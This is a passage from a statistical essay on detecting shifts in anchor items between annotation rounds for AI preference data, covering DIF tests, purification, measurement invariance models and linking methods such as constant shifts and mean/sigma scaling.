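where $S$ is the rater's matching count and $R$ is 0 in spring and 1 in autumn. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ does not, the anchor has shifted equally for everyone, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the size of the shift depends on the rater's leaning, and the DIF is non-uniform.

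To simplify the arithmetic, let $S$ be 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band. For the anchor above, $\beta_2$ is −0.81 and $\beta_3$ is zero. Suppose that on a second anchor the low band again falls from 30 cautious choices to 20, but the high band rises from 32 to 40. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 1.09 and the delta is −0.2, so the anchor looks stable. In the regression, however, $\beta_3$ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.62. If the true $\beta_3$ were zero, an estimate this far from zero would occur in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons.

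The gap between the bands could widen if news of an accidental overdose made cautious people more cautious while others grew tired of being warned. It could narrow, making $\beta_3$ negative, if autumn raters skimmed one very long anchor and both bands drifted towards 50–50 on it. The overall share may hardly change in either case.

If $S$ is the actual count, the regression also doesn't require sorting raters into bands. This helps when there are few raters, but the regression then assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the count.

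### Comparing an anchor's difficulty between rounds

A team can also fit the Rasch model to each round separately and compare the two difficulties of every anchor, where difficulty is how strongly the pair pulls raters away from the cautious answer. For each anchor, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, describe a test that comes down to

$$t = \frac{(b_{\text{autumn}} - b_{\text{spring}}) - c}{SE}$$

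where $c$ is the amount by which the whole autumn scale has to move to line up with the spring scale. If an anchor's difficulty goes from −0.85 to −0.05 with a standard error of 0.31, and $c$ is zero, $t$ is 2.6. If the other anchors also became harder, so that $c$ is 0.4, the same anchor has a $t$ of only 1.3.

This approach suits the design in which each rater judges only four of the eight runs of anchors. Two raters who both made 12 cautious choices out of 20 may have judged different pairs, so their counts aren't comparable. The Rasch model accounts for this because it estimates each rater's leaning from the anchors that rater judged.

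For models with more parameters, analysts can draw an item's curve for each group, showing the probability of a given answer at every level of the trait, and measure the gap between the curves. Oshima and Morris (2008) explain these methods in *An NCME Instructional Module on Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests*. Where the curves cross, gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so Wallin and Huang give both a signed and an absolute summary. They also recommend looking at the gap in probabilities. A shift of 0.81 logits lowers an anchor at 50% to 31%, but lowers one at 95% only to 89%.

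Working psychometricians often skip the significance test and use a fixed threshold. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) describes two American medical boards that stop holding a question at its old difficulty if its difficulty has moved by at least 0.6 logits. Other psychometricians use 0.5. (The ETS limits of 1.0 and 1.5 are equivalent to 0.43 and 0.64 logits.) At the family medicine board, 10% to 25% of anchors usually cross the threshold. At the paediatrics board, 5% to 15% do in examinations with more than 500 candidates, and 10% to 30% do in the smaller subspecialty ones.

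Much of this may be ordinary variation. In the mathematics tests used earlier to estimate how many anchors a project needs, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.39 logits. If that spread is typical and the shifts are roughly normally distributed, about 12% of anchors would move by more than 0.6 logits through ordinary variation alone. The higher figures for small examinations also suggest this, since small samples add noise.

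### Moved relative to what?

All these tests compare an anchor with the other anchors, so the result depends on how the others moved. Suppose four anchors began evenly split. By autumn, the cautious share has fallen by one logit to 27% on each of the first three, while the fourth is still at 50%.

One explanation is that three anchors moved by −1 and the fourth stayed. Another is that raters' general leaning towards caution fell by one logit, which shifted the first three anchors, while the fourth also moved by +1 and cancelled the fall. As in the earlier five-anchor example, both explanations predict the same choices. The team has to add an assumption to choose between them, and at least three are reasonable.

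| Assumption | General shift in leaning | Movement of anchors 1 to 3 | Movement of anchor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 4 stayed put | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The anchors' own movements cancel out | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Most anchors stayed put | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Matching raters on all the anchors, as in the Mantel–Haenszel test, is close to assuming that the anchors' movements cancel out. Strobl and colleagues warn that when they don't, this approach produces far too many false alarms. In the example, it makes the fourth anchor appear to have moved a lot and each of the others a little, which is wrong under both explanations.

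More raters won't help a team find which anchors have moved, but knowing the texts may. If the first three anchors concern medicines and the fourth is a pair of bread recipes, the team might find it easier to believe that people have tired of medical warnings than that they now want more caution in bread recipes. Before the autumn round, the team noted how stable it expected each anchor to be, and those notes are better evidence than an explanation it thinks of afterwards.

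### Purification and its circularity

Analysts usually try to solve the problem by purification, in which they drop the items that seem to have moved and test again. But the first list of suspect anchors still depends on a scale that includes the anchors that moved.

In this example, some of ten anchors really fell by one logit and the rest did not move. With 100 raters in each round, the standard error of an anchor's movement is about 0.3 logits, so its movement has to differ from the average movement by about 0.6 logits to be significant. The table leaves out sampling error to show the results the procedure tends towards.

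| Anchors that really fell | Average movement | Apparent movement of those that fell | Apparent movement of the rest | What purification removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | The four that fell |
| 5 of 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Nothing |
| 7 of 10 | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | The three that stayed |

With four fallen anchors, the procedure eventually reaches the right answer. On the first pass, because of sampling error, it would flag about two of the four and also one or two of the six stable anchors. With five, the fallen and stable anchors hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Swamping is when good items look bad because of the other items in the set.

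When seven anchors have fallen, the procedure removes the stable ones. The seven that remain agree perfectly with one another, so every later test confirms them and the list stops changing. Wallin and Huang note that convergence doesn't establish that the remaining anchors are sound.

Even so, purification usually helps. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, compared the Mantel–Haenszel test with and without it in 40 simulated conditions. Purification generally improved the results when all the DIF ran in one direction, and made them slightly worse when DIF in opposite directions balanced out. They recommend it when the pattern is unknown. Annotation projects probably face one-directional DIF more often, since a new instruction or a change of mood tends to push many pairs the same way, but this kind of DIF can also affect a majority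 of the anchors.

### Testing pairs of anchors

Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, think the usual question is wrongly put, because the data reveal only how difficult items are relative to one another. So they test pairs. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in anchor $i$'s estimated difficulty between rounds, the test concerns

$$\Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

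Any constant added to all the autumn difficulties cancels when the changes in two anchors are compared, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of reference. In the example with four anchors, the first three changed by the same amount, which differs from the fourth anchor's change by one logit. The analyst can conclude that the anchors form two clusters that have moved apart, but not which cluster moved. Even when the difference between two anchors' changes is zero, both may have moved by the same amount.

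Comparing anchors in pairs makes a shift harder to detect. If an anchor's log-odds fell by 0.81, the drop is 2.7 standard errors when measured against all the anchors together, but only about 1.9 against any one stable anchor, because the second anchor adds as much noise as the first. Forty anchors also make 780 pairs to compare. A project that wrote down its expectations can reasonably compromise by comparing groups of anchors, such as all the medical ones with all the cooking ones.

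### Methods that need no chosen anchors

Several newer methods identify the anchors that moved without requiring the analyst to specify in advance which ones are stable. They shift the autumn scale to make the pattern of movement as simple as possible, but they define simplicity differently.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* chooses the general shift that minimizes the sum of the anchors' absolute movements relative to that shift. In the Rasch model, this is the median movement of the anchors. The four anchors moved by −1, −1, −1 and 0, so the median is −1 and the method flags the fourth. It finds the true general shift whenever more than half the anchors moved only by that shift. In the Rasch model, it also works with fewer, as long as fewer than half the anchors rose relative to the shift and fewer than half fell. With 40 anchors, for example, 10 could move only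 by the shift while 15 rose and 15 fell relative to it. If 22 fell and 8 rose, the method would give the wrong answer.

Strobl and colleagues use the Gini index, an economic measure of wealth inequality, to find the general shift that leaves a few anchors with nearly all the remaining movement and the rest with almost none. For the four anchors, the index is 0.75 if the general shift is −1 and 0.25 if it is zero, so this method also gives −1.

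Other methods rely on the same assumption in different ways. The lasso, for example, estimates all the movements at once with a penalty that shrinks small ones to exactly zero, and robust scaling treats moved items as outliers when it aligns the two scales. Wallin and Huang stress that all of these methods need some assumption.

In testing, it is fairly safe to assume that most items are sound, because content experts have reviewed every question and the testing company expects to repair or remove only a few. An annotation project has less reason to assume this. Suppose 24 of its 40 anchors are about health and 16 are about cooking, and people tire of medical warnings between rounds, so all the health anchors fall by half a logit. With either the median or the Gini index, the health anchors would be treated as fixed and the 16 cooking anchors would appear to have moved towards caution.

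However, the team would see a warning if it plotted the Gini index against the possible shifts. The plot has one peak of 0.6, where the health anchors line up, and another of 0.4, where the cooking anchors do. Strobl and colleagues treat extra peaks as a sign that clusters of items measure something besides the main trait. A team that finds two peaks should report both solutions. It can also make the majority assumption more defensible beforehand by choosing clearly more than half its anchors from topics on which it expects opinion to stay stable.

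Using the same data to choose the sound anchors and then test the others usually makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, because they are calculated as if the anchors had been chosen in advance. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* was written largely to solve this problem, and its method gives valid p-values if its assumption about the general shift holds.

### Forty tests and a hundred raters

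A project that tests 40 stable anchors at the 5% level should expect two false alarms, and has an 87% chance of at least one. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the American testing organisation ACT, likewise concludes from simulations of the Mantel–Haenszel test that if only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of the flags may be errors.

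The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 anchors would need a p-value below 0.00125. The anchor with a delta of −1.91 has a p-value of 0.008, so it would be flagged if tested alone but not as one of 40. A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th with $0.05k/40$. Under this rule the anchor would be flagged only if at least six others had p-values about as small or smaller. That is reasonable, because seven such anchors among 40 are stronger evidence of movement than one.

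Both corrections make real movement harder to detect. With 100 raters a round, even an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a movement only if the movement is at least about 0.85 logits, enough to take an evenly split anchor to 30%. Detecting a movement of half a logit as reliably would take about 290 raters a round. Hiring 400 raters and giving each of them ten anchors helps to detect a general shift but not the movement of a single anchor, because each anchor still gets 100 judgments. It also bases the matching count on ten anchors instead of 40.

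Matching also requires enough raters at each count. Two hundred raters spread over 41 possible counts average about five per count, and a count with raters from only one round adds nothing to the Mantel–Haenszel ratio. Michaelides had about 1,300 pupils on each version of the test but still had one group of only 13, and suggests merging neighbouring groups in such cases. Wider groups match raters less exactly, though, so part of a general fall in caution can look like movement of individual anchors. Four or five groups are probably about right for 200 raters.

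When samples are small, it is often best to test anchors as a group. If eight medical anchors each fell by 0.4 logits relative to the rest, each would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the team would probably flag none of them. Their average would be 3.7 standard errors from zero, provided that a rater's choices on the eight are unrelated once the rater's general leaning is accounted for. The evidence is weaker if some raters are especially cautious about medicine. The team should define the group before it sees the autumn data, because a group chosen afterwards could be made up of anchors that happened to fall.

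With thousands of raters, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* suggests recalculating the test as if the sample had been 100. A shift then becomes significant at about 0.55 logits, close to the half-logit rule.

None of these tests can detect movement that all the anchors share, because matching removes it. A flag is only a reason to reread the anchor, and whether to keep it in the link between rounds is a separate decision.

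### Interpretation differences in preference data

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need DIF analysis for the preference data used to train chatbots. They give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each annotator can be consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference. Finding it requires a record of who made each judgment and several items that measure the same quality.

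They did not run a DIF test on their own two datasets, which they used to study consistency. They also note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. An anchor set that identifiable raters judge in every round would supply much of the missing data. If the autumn instructions newly defined a helpful answer as one that gives the user practical steps, anchors that pair a practical answer with a comforting one should shift towards the practical answer, while pairs of equally practical answers should not shift.

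## Testing measurement invariance with multi-group factor models

Testing anchors one at a time gives a team 40 separate results, most of them based on too few judgments to detect anything but a large shift. Psychologists and survey researchers more often fit one model to all the items at once and check how much of the model can be the same across groups. In an annotation project, the groups are rounds, the people are raters, and the variables are their ratings of the anchors. The method works best for ratings on a scale, so most of the examples below use anchors scored from 1 to 5.

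Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls a set of measurements invariant if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $x$ is a person's ratings, $w$ is their level of the trait, $v$ is their group and $F$ is the probability distribution. Here the trait is how favourably a rater tends to judge AI answers. If we know a rater's trait, learning that they worked in autumn should not change our prediction of their ratings.

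The average trait level can differ between rounds even when invariance holds. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes scores comparable without making them equal.

A finding of invariance applies only to the grouping that the analyst tested. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once researchers also divide them by age. Similarly, the spring and autumn rounds may look alike even though younger and older raters have moved in opposite directions on an anchor.

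### One model for all the anchors

To test the definition, analysts usually assume a factor model, in which the rating that rater $j$ gives anchor $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \tau_i + \lambda_i\eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The intercept $\tau_i$ is the average rating from people whose trait is zero. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the average rating rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as a rater's dislike of one joke or an accidental click. If an anchor has an intercept of 3.2 and a loading of 1, a rater whose trait is 0.5 gives it 3.7 on average. With a loading of 0.4, the same rater would give it 3.4 on average.

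An anchor's average in a round is therefore $\tau_i + \lambda_i\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the round's average trait. Since the trait has no natural zero, analysts usually set $\kappa$ to zero in the first round. The model closely resembles the two-parameter model. The loading corresponds to the discrimination, and the intercept corresponds to the difficulty with its sign reversed.

Analysts then require more and more of the model to be the same in both rounds.

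| Level | What must be the same | What it permits | How it might fail in annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which anchors depend on which trait | No comparison of numbers | Autumn raters start to judge tone and accuracy as separate qualities |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Comparing how the trait relates to other things, such as age | Autumn raters hardly let their general leniency affect one very long answer |
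| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Comparing the average trait | A new instruction lowers ratings of medical answers only |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same comparisons as scalar invariance | Autumn raters hurry, so their ratings scatter more |

Anchor items need scalar invariance because a project uses them to compare averages. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts are free to differ, any change in an anchor's average could come from its intercept, so the model could not determine the trait's average. Yet a review of applied psychology studies, cited in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007), found that 99% had tested the loadings and only 12% had tested the intercepts.

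Experts disagree about the strict level. Meredith argues for it on grounds of fairness, because if one group's scores are noisier, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of getting a job. Wu and colleagues also want all four levels. Leitgöb and colleagues reply that error variances don't affect whether averages are comparable, and that most applied studies leave them out. Error variances are still worth checking in an annotation project, because a rise can reveal careless raters when the averages have stayed the same.

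Some changes to the instrument are more likely than others to break invariance. In the survey experiments that Leitgöb and colleagues review, switching between 5, 7 and 11 scale points broke both metric and scalar invariance, as did changing how many of the points had verbal labels. Rewording the middle option or reversing the order of the options usually preserved invariance. Phones, tablets and desktop computers gave comparable results with ordinary buttons, but not with sliders.

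People can also understand the same word differently. When a survey asked 3,695 people in six countries what "civil disobedience" meant to them, those in Canada and the United States associated it with violence, while the others did not. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that raters may interpret criteria such as "helpful" differently. They recommend personalising AI systems if raters value different things, and fixing the instructions if raters merely read the criterion differently.

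### Three anchors

In this example, 100 raters score three anchors in spring and 100 others score them in autumn. All the loadings are 1. The anchors' average ratings fall by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50 between the rounds.

If the analyst forces the intercepts to be equal, only a lower trait in autumn can account for the falls. The best estimate of the trait's change is then the average change in the anchors, −0.23, which is too large for two of them and less than half the third's fall. If the analyst lets the third intercept differ, the trait changes by −0.10 and the third anchor's intercept by −0.40, and the model fits every average exactly.

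Analysts choose between the two models by comparing their chi-square statistics, which measure how badly each model fits. Extra constraints worsen the fit even when they are true, but in that case the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution. Suppose the trait and the errors each have a variance of 0.5, so ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Forcing equal intercepts then adds about 10.5 to chi-square, with two degrees of freedom. If the intercepts were equal, an increase this large would occur in about one in 200 comparisons, so the analyst rejects equal intercepts.

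The test result depends heavily on the number of raters. With 30 raters per round, the same averages would give a p-value of 0.20, and the team would conclude that the intercepts were equal even though one anchor had moved by 0.40 more than the others. With 1,000 per round, an extra movement of 0.10 would be significant. Wu and colleagues point out that a non-significant result is at best weak evidence that the parameters are equal.

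### Cut-offs and their weaknesses

Because of this dependence on sample size, researchers mostly use fit indices. The most popular is the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures the model's misfit against that of a baseline model with uncorrelated items:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Cheung and Rensvold (2002) simulated data from two groups to see how 20 fit indices changed when constraints were added, and recommended three of them. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that were not invariant and arrived at a much stricter limit on how much fit may worsen. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire for children, uses a common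 set of limits and notes that there is no consensus on them.

| Index | Largest acceptable change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | Fall of 0.01 | Cheung and Rensvold |
| Gamma hat | Fall of 0.001 | Cheung and Rensvold |
| McDonald's noncentrality index | Fall of 0.02 | Cheung and Rensvold |
| CFI | Fall of 0.002 | Meade and colleagues |
| RMSEA, a measure of approximate misfit | Rise of 0.015 | *Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* |
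| SRMR, the typical leftover correlation | Rise of 0.030 for loadings, 0.010 for intercepts | *Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* |

The two limits for CFI differ by a factor of five, so researchers can choose the one that gives the result they want. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies reporting these alternative indices also tended to report higher levels of invariance. Perhaps the indices are more lenient than chi-square at the sample sizes researchers use.

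CFI also depends on how strongly the items correlate. In the example, the three anchors correlate at 0.5, and forcing equal intercepts lowers CFI from 1 to about 0.95. If they correlated at only 0.2, with the same spread of ratings and the same three falls, CFI would drop to about 0.84, even though the evidence against equal intercepts would be weaker (chi-square would rise by only about 6.6, with a p-value near 0.04). Anchors often correlate weakly, so a limit of 0.01 on the change in CFI is a poor guide for them.

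Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers seldom test the configural model properly, although every later comparison starts from it. With three anchors and one trait, the configural model can't be tested, because it has as many loadings and error variances as there are variances and covariances to explain. A project needs at least four anchors for each trait to test whether one trait explains the responses to them.

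### Partial and approximate invariance

Full invariance is rare in surveys. A common fallback is partial invariance, in which analysts estimate separate parameters in each group for the items that differ between groups and use the remaining items to compare averages. In 1989 Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some later studies found this insufficient, while Pokropek and colleagues found in a detailed 2019 simulation that it works under various conditions.

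The estimate of −0.10 comes from a partial invariance model that holds the intercepts of the first two anchors equal across rounds and frees the third. A model that holds the third anchor's intercept equal and frees the other two fits just as well. Preferring the first model because it has fewer free intercepts again means assuming that most of the anchors did not shift.

Simplicity sometimes doesn't determine which parameter to free. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, give the example of a health questionnaire in which freeing either the family item or the friendships item improves the fit equally, and freeing one makes it unnecessary to free the other. They recommend starting with an overall test, to limit false alarms, and then freeing parameters in several orders to see which changes recur.

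Alignment automates the search by starting from the configural model, where every parameter can differ, and setting the average trait so that as few differences as possible remain. The common version minimises roughly the sum of the square roots of the differences, which favours solutions with many exact matches, even if one gap is large. For the three anchors, the sum is 1.25 at a trait change of −0.23 and 0.63 at −0.10, so the alignment estimate is −0.10.

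A rule of thumb is that alignment works if less than 20% of the parameters differ, but Leitgöb and colleagues note that it has also worked when half did. Its success depends on whether the true pattern is also the simplest one. If most of the anchors really moved together, alignment will attribute their movement to the trait, as the median and the Gini index did in the example of 24 health anchors and 16 cooking anchors.

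Bayesian approximate invariance instead assumes that every item moves a little. The analyst gives the difference between two rounds' intercepts a prior distribution centred on zero, often with a variance of 0.01, which means that most differences should be smaller than 0.2. The method works well when many small movements cancel out, but badly when there is one large movement, as the last row shows.

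| Method | Change in average trait | Own movement of anchors 1 and 2 | Own movement of anchor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intercepts | −0.23 | 0 (forced) | 0 (forced) |
| Third intercept free | −0.10 | 0 (forced) | −0.40 |
| Alignment | −0.10 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Bayesian, prior variance 0.01 | −0.23 | +0.07 | −0.13 |

The prior pulls the third anchor's movement towards zero and pushes the two stable anchors' movement away from zero. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution with this method when differences are large or systematic.

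When a project has many rounds, mixture multigroup factor analysis can sort them into clusters that share loadings or intercepts. If a project ran seven monthly rounds under old instructions and five under new ones, this method should find two clusters, whereas alignment and the Bayesian method would both tend to treat the seven as normal and the five as outliers. A project with two labelling vendors could also test whether each vendor's ratings are invariant over time. If they are, the team can compare the changes within each vendor, even if it can't compare the two vendors' levels.

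### Ratings in steps

The factor model treats ratings as continuous, but raters can only choose whole numbers. Leitgöb and colleagues consider this acceptable when the scale has at least five options and the ratings aren't too lopsided. Ratings of anchors chosen for being very good or very bad will often be lopsided.

Ordinal models assume that a rater's judgment of an answer is continuous and unobserved, and that thresholds divide its range into the available ratings. If judgments of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 and the thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a judgment of 1.7 becomes a 5 and a judgment of 0.9 becomes a 4. If the autumn instructions then reserve a 5 for flawless answers, which moves the top threshold from 1.5 to 2.0, a judgment of 1.7 becomes a 4.

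| Average judgment of the anchor | Share of 5s in spring | Share of 5s in autumn | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong answer) | 31% | 16% | 0.15 |
| 0 (middling answer) | 7% | 2% | 0.04 |
| −1 (weak answer) | 0.6% | 0.1% | Less than 0.01 |

The raters apply the same new rule to all three answers, but an analyst who treats the ratings as continuous would probably conclude that they had turned against the strong one. An ordinal analysis first estimates the thresholds and the correlations between the unobserved judgments, and checks that the thresholds are equal in both rounds. It then fits the factor model to those judgments and tests the loadings and intercepts.

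When raters have only two options, such as accepting or rejecting an answer or choosing between two answers, an anchor has a single threshold, so much less can be tested. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change in discrete variables*, which analysed patients' answers about their health, could test the yes-or-no questions only for shifts in intercepts. Such data can't distinguish a weaker loading from a noisier group of people, much as pairwise choices can't distinguish weights from noise.

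### Response shift

When patients rate their own quality of life before and after treatment, the treatment may change their health, and the experience of illness may change what the questions mean to them. Health researchers call the second effect response shift. Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, linked its three types to changes in the parameters of the factor model. The patient examples here come from Verdam and colleagues.

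| Type of change | Parameter that changes | Example from patients | Possible counterpart in annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | An intercept | Patients get used to nausea and rate the same nausea lower | Raters get used to warnings and mark them down less |
| Reprioritisation | The size of a loading | Anxiety becomes more important to mental health | Tone becomes more important to how raters judge an answer |
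| Reconceptualisation | Which items have loadings | Patients start to see relations at work as part of physical health | Raters start to see brevity as part of safety |
| "True" change | The average trait | Physical health deteriorates | Raters become less favourable to all the anchors |

Analysts can divide an item's change between two rounds into three parts. Leitgöb and colleagues write this as

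$$\Delta\mu_i = \Delta\tau_i + \Delta\lambda_i\,\kappa_2 + \lambda_{i1}\,\Delta\kappa$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the first round to the second, $\kappa_2$ is the second round's average trait and $\lambda_{i1}$ is the first round's loading. The parts are recalibration, reprioritisation and true change, in that order. The third anchor's fall of 0.50 consists of 0.40 from recalibration, nothing from reprioritisation and 0.10 from true change.

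These names imply more than the estimates can support. Recalibration that affects all items equally does not show up in the intercepts. If patients got used to all their symptoms equally, or autumn raters became stricter by 0.10 on every anchor, the model would show a change in the average trait, which would be labelled true change. The algebraic reason is the same one that lets a uniform change in severity pass for a change in values. An intercept can also move without any recalibration. Verdam and colleagues describe patients whose pain falls more than their other symptoms, who may have adapted to the pain or may simply have had painkillers.

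According to *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, the factor-model approach also assumes that response shift affects only a minority of items and moves most people the same way. *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies* reviewed 107 articles, of which 76 detected response shift, including 26 of the 35 that used Oort's method. Many of those findings could be ordinary changes in single items, as in the painkiller example.

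### When raters share few items

Factor models are fitted to correlations, so they need many people to rate the same items. In many annotation projects, only two or three people judge each item, and they have few or no other items in common, which leaves no useful correlations.

Even the made-up project with 40 shared anchors would have trouble fitting such a model. A model with one trait needs a loading, an intercept and an error variance for each anchor, so 120 parameters a round would be estimated from 100 raters. If each rater judges only half the anchors, as in the design with eight runs, any two runs have about 21 raters in common. A correlation based on 21 people has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the correlation of about 0.17 between preference anchors in that project. That correlation implies standardised loadings of roughly 0.4, barely meeting the minimum of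 0.3 to 0.4 that Leitgöb and colleagues mention as acceptable.

One remedy is to combine anchors before fitting the model. If every rater judges all 40 anchors, the team can average the ratings into five topic scores of eight anchors each. Averaging cancels much of the error, so the five scores would correlate at about 0.6 and the model would have only 15 parameters a round. But averaging also hides shifts in opposite directions within a topic.

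Another option is a MIMIC model (multiple indicators, multiple causes), which pools the rounds and uses the round to predict both the trait and the ratings of particular anchors. It needs fewer raters than a multi-group model, but its standard form assumes equal loadings, so like the Mantel–Haenszel test it can miss non-uniform DIF. If the same people return in autumn, the model should let the errors on the same anchor correlate between rounds, because raters may remember the anchors, and someone who disliked a particular joke in spring will probably still dislike it.

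### Do comparisons need invariance at all?

Survey researchers have argued about this for years, mostly over international comparisons of values. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, attribute much non-invariance to scales having fixed ends. When a country's average is near the end of a scale, answers have little room to vary, so items correlate less even if people understand them well. Welzel and colleagues would rather judge a measure of values by whether it relates to other national characteristics as theory predicts.

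Greater leniency alone can lower the correlation between two anchors that raters accept or reject. If the underlying judgments correlate at 0.5 and raters accept each answer half the time, their recorded choices correlate at 0.33. If a more lenient pool with the same underlying correlation accepts each answer 95% of the time, the recorded correlation is 0.20.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordinal answers already deal with this, since they estimate the underlying correlation. They also object to the proposed alternative of checking whether a measure of values relates to other characteristics across countries, because it assumes that the measure's scores are comparable across countries, which is the point in dispute. They seem right about the statistics, and annotation teams can avoid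 the problem by using ordinal models and limiting the number of lopsided anchors.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) go further in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. Their main worry is that an item stops contributing to the comparison of averages when analysts free its parameters, so a statistical rule has in effect changed what the test measures. In the example with three anchors, −0.10 is the average fall of the first two, and the third has no effect on it.

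That can be a serious loss. Meredith argues that item bias probably comes from a second trait that the test was not meant to measure. If the third anchor is a medical answer, that trait could be trust in AI health advice, which a project tracking public attitudes to AI may well want to measure.

For anchors, I think the answer depends on what the team does with the number.

A team can report that autumn raters scored these three texts 0.23 lower on average than spring raters did without assuming invariance, but it needs some invariance to apply that drop to other texts. If the target items are a similar mix of ordinary and medical answers, −0.23 is the better estimate of how much stricter the judging became. If the third anchor's score fell because the text recommends an app that has since closed, −0.10 is the better estimate. When the team can't tell which is the case, it should report the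 results using both values.

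## Putting two rounds on a common scale

Once a team has decided which anchors to trust, it can use them to convert the results of one round to the scale of another. This is called linking, or equating if the converted scores are interchangeable with the other round's scores. Every linking method relies on the anchors having kept their value, at least on average. The methods differ in what else they allow to change between rounds.

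### A constant shift

The simplest link adds the same number to every autumn score, namely the average difference between the anchors' spring and autumn scores:

$$x^* = x + B, \qquad B = \bar a_{\text{spring}} - \bar a_{\text{autumn}}$$

In the made-up project with spring and autumn rounds, the anchors' log-odds of a cautious choice fell from 0.41 to 0.08, so $B$ is 0.33. A target pair that split the autumn raters evenly would have split about 58–42 in favor of the cautious answer in spring. This conversion is safe if the raters' leaning changed by the same amount on every pair, which would leave the anchors' log-odds as spread out in autumn as in spring.

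Meta used a constant shift to compare machine translation across languages. Each language needs its own evaluators, and some groups are stricter than others. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022), every evaluator therefore also rated the same calibration set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. They scored from 1 to 5 how closely a machine translation matched the meaning of a human one. The pairs covered the whole range of quality, and evaluators in earlier rounds had agreed on their scores. If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and an evaluator's average is 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all of that evaluator's other scores. For the final results, they calculated one shift per language.

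Across 14 languages, the shifts ranged from −0.41 for Slovenian to +0.49 for Bulgarian, so the most lenient and strictest groups differed by almost a full point on a five-point scale. Applying the shifts lowered the score for translations from Hindi into English from 4.94 to 4.64 and raised the score for Portuguese from 4.61 to 4.65, which put Portuguese ahead. Licht and colleagues had expected Portuguese to do better because it is closer to English and had more training data. The scores' correlation with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 0.80 to 0.85. This is modest evidence for the adjustment, since they call BLEU scores "notoriously meaningless" and have no true scores to check against.

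The link also depends on evaluators being equally strict in both tasks, which survey researchers call response consistency. In the calibration set, evaluators compared two English sentences, but in the real task they compared a sentence with its translation into another language. Licht and colleagues assume that evaluators applied the same standards to both.

Meta's more recent *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses far fewer calibration items. Each vendor delivery included only 20, which the team used to check whether raters understood the guidelines. The team also looked for sentences on which raters differed by two points or more, and sent a delivery back if these made up much more than 3% of it. Twenty items are enough to catch a misunderstanding but too few to calculate a shift. If the differences between a rater's scores and the agreed ones have a standard deviation of 0.7, the estimated shift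 has a standard error of 0.16 with 20 items and 0.02 with 1,000.

### A shift with a stretch

If the anchors are closer together in one round than in the other, a constant shift isn't enough. The mean/sigma method also matches their spread:

$$x^* = Ax + B, \qquad A = \frac{s_{\text{round 1}}}{s_{\text{round 2}}}, \qquad B = \bar a_{\text{round 1}} - A\,\bar a_{\text{round 2}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the anchors' scores in a round.

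Suppose raters compare several answers to one prompt, and the team fits a Bradley–Terry model to each round. Four anchor answers appear in both rounds, and round 2 adds a new answer.

| Answer | Strength in round 1 | Strength in round 2 | Round 2 on the scale of round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
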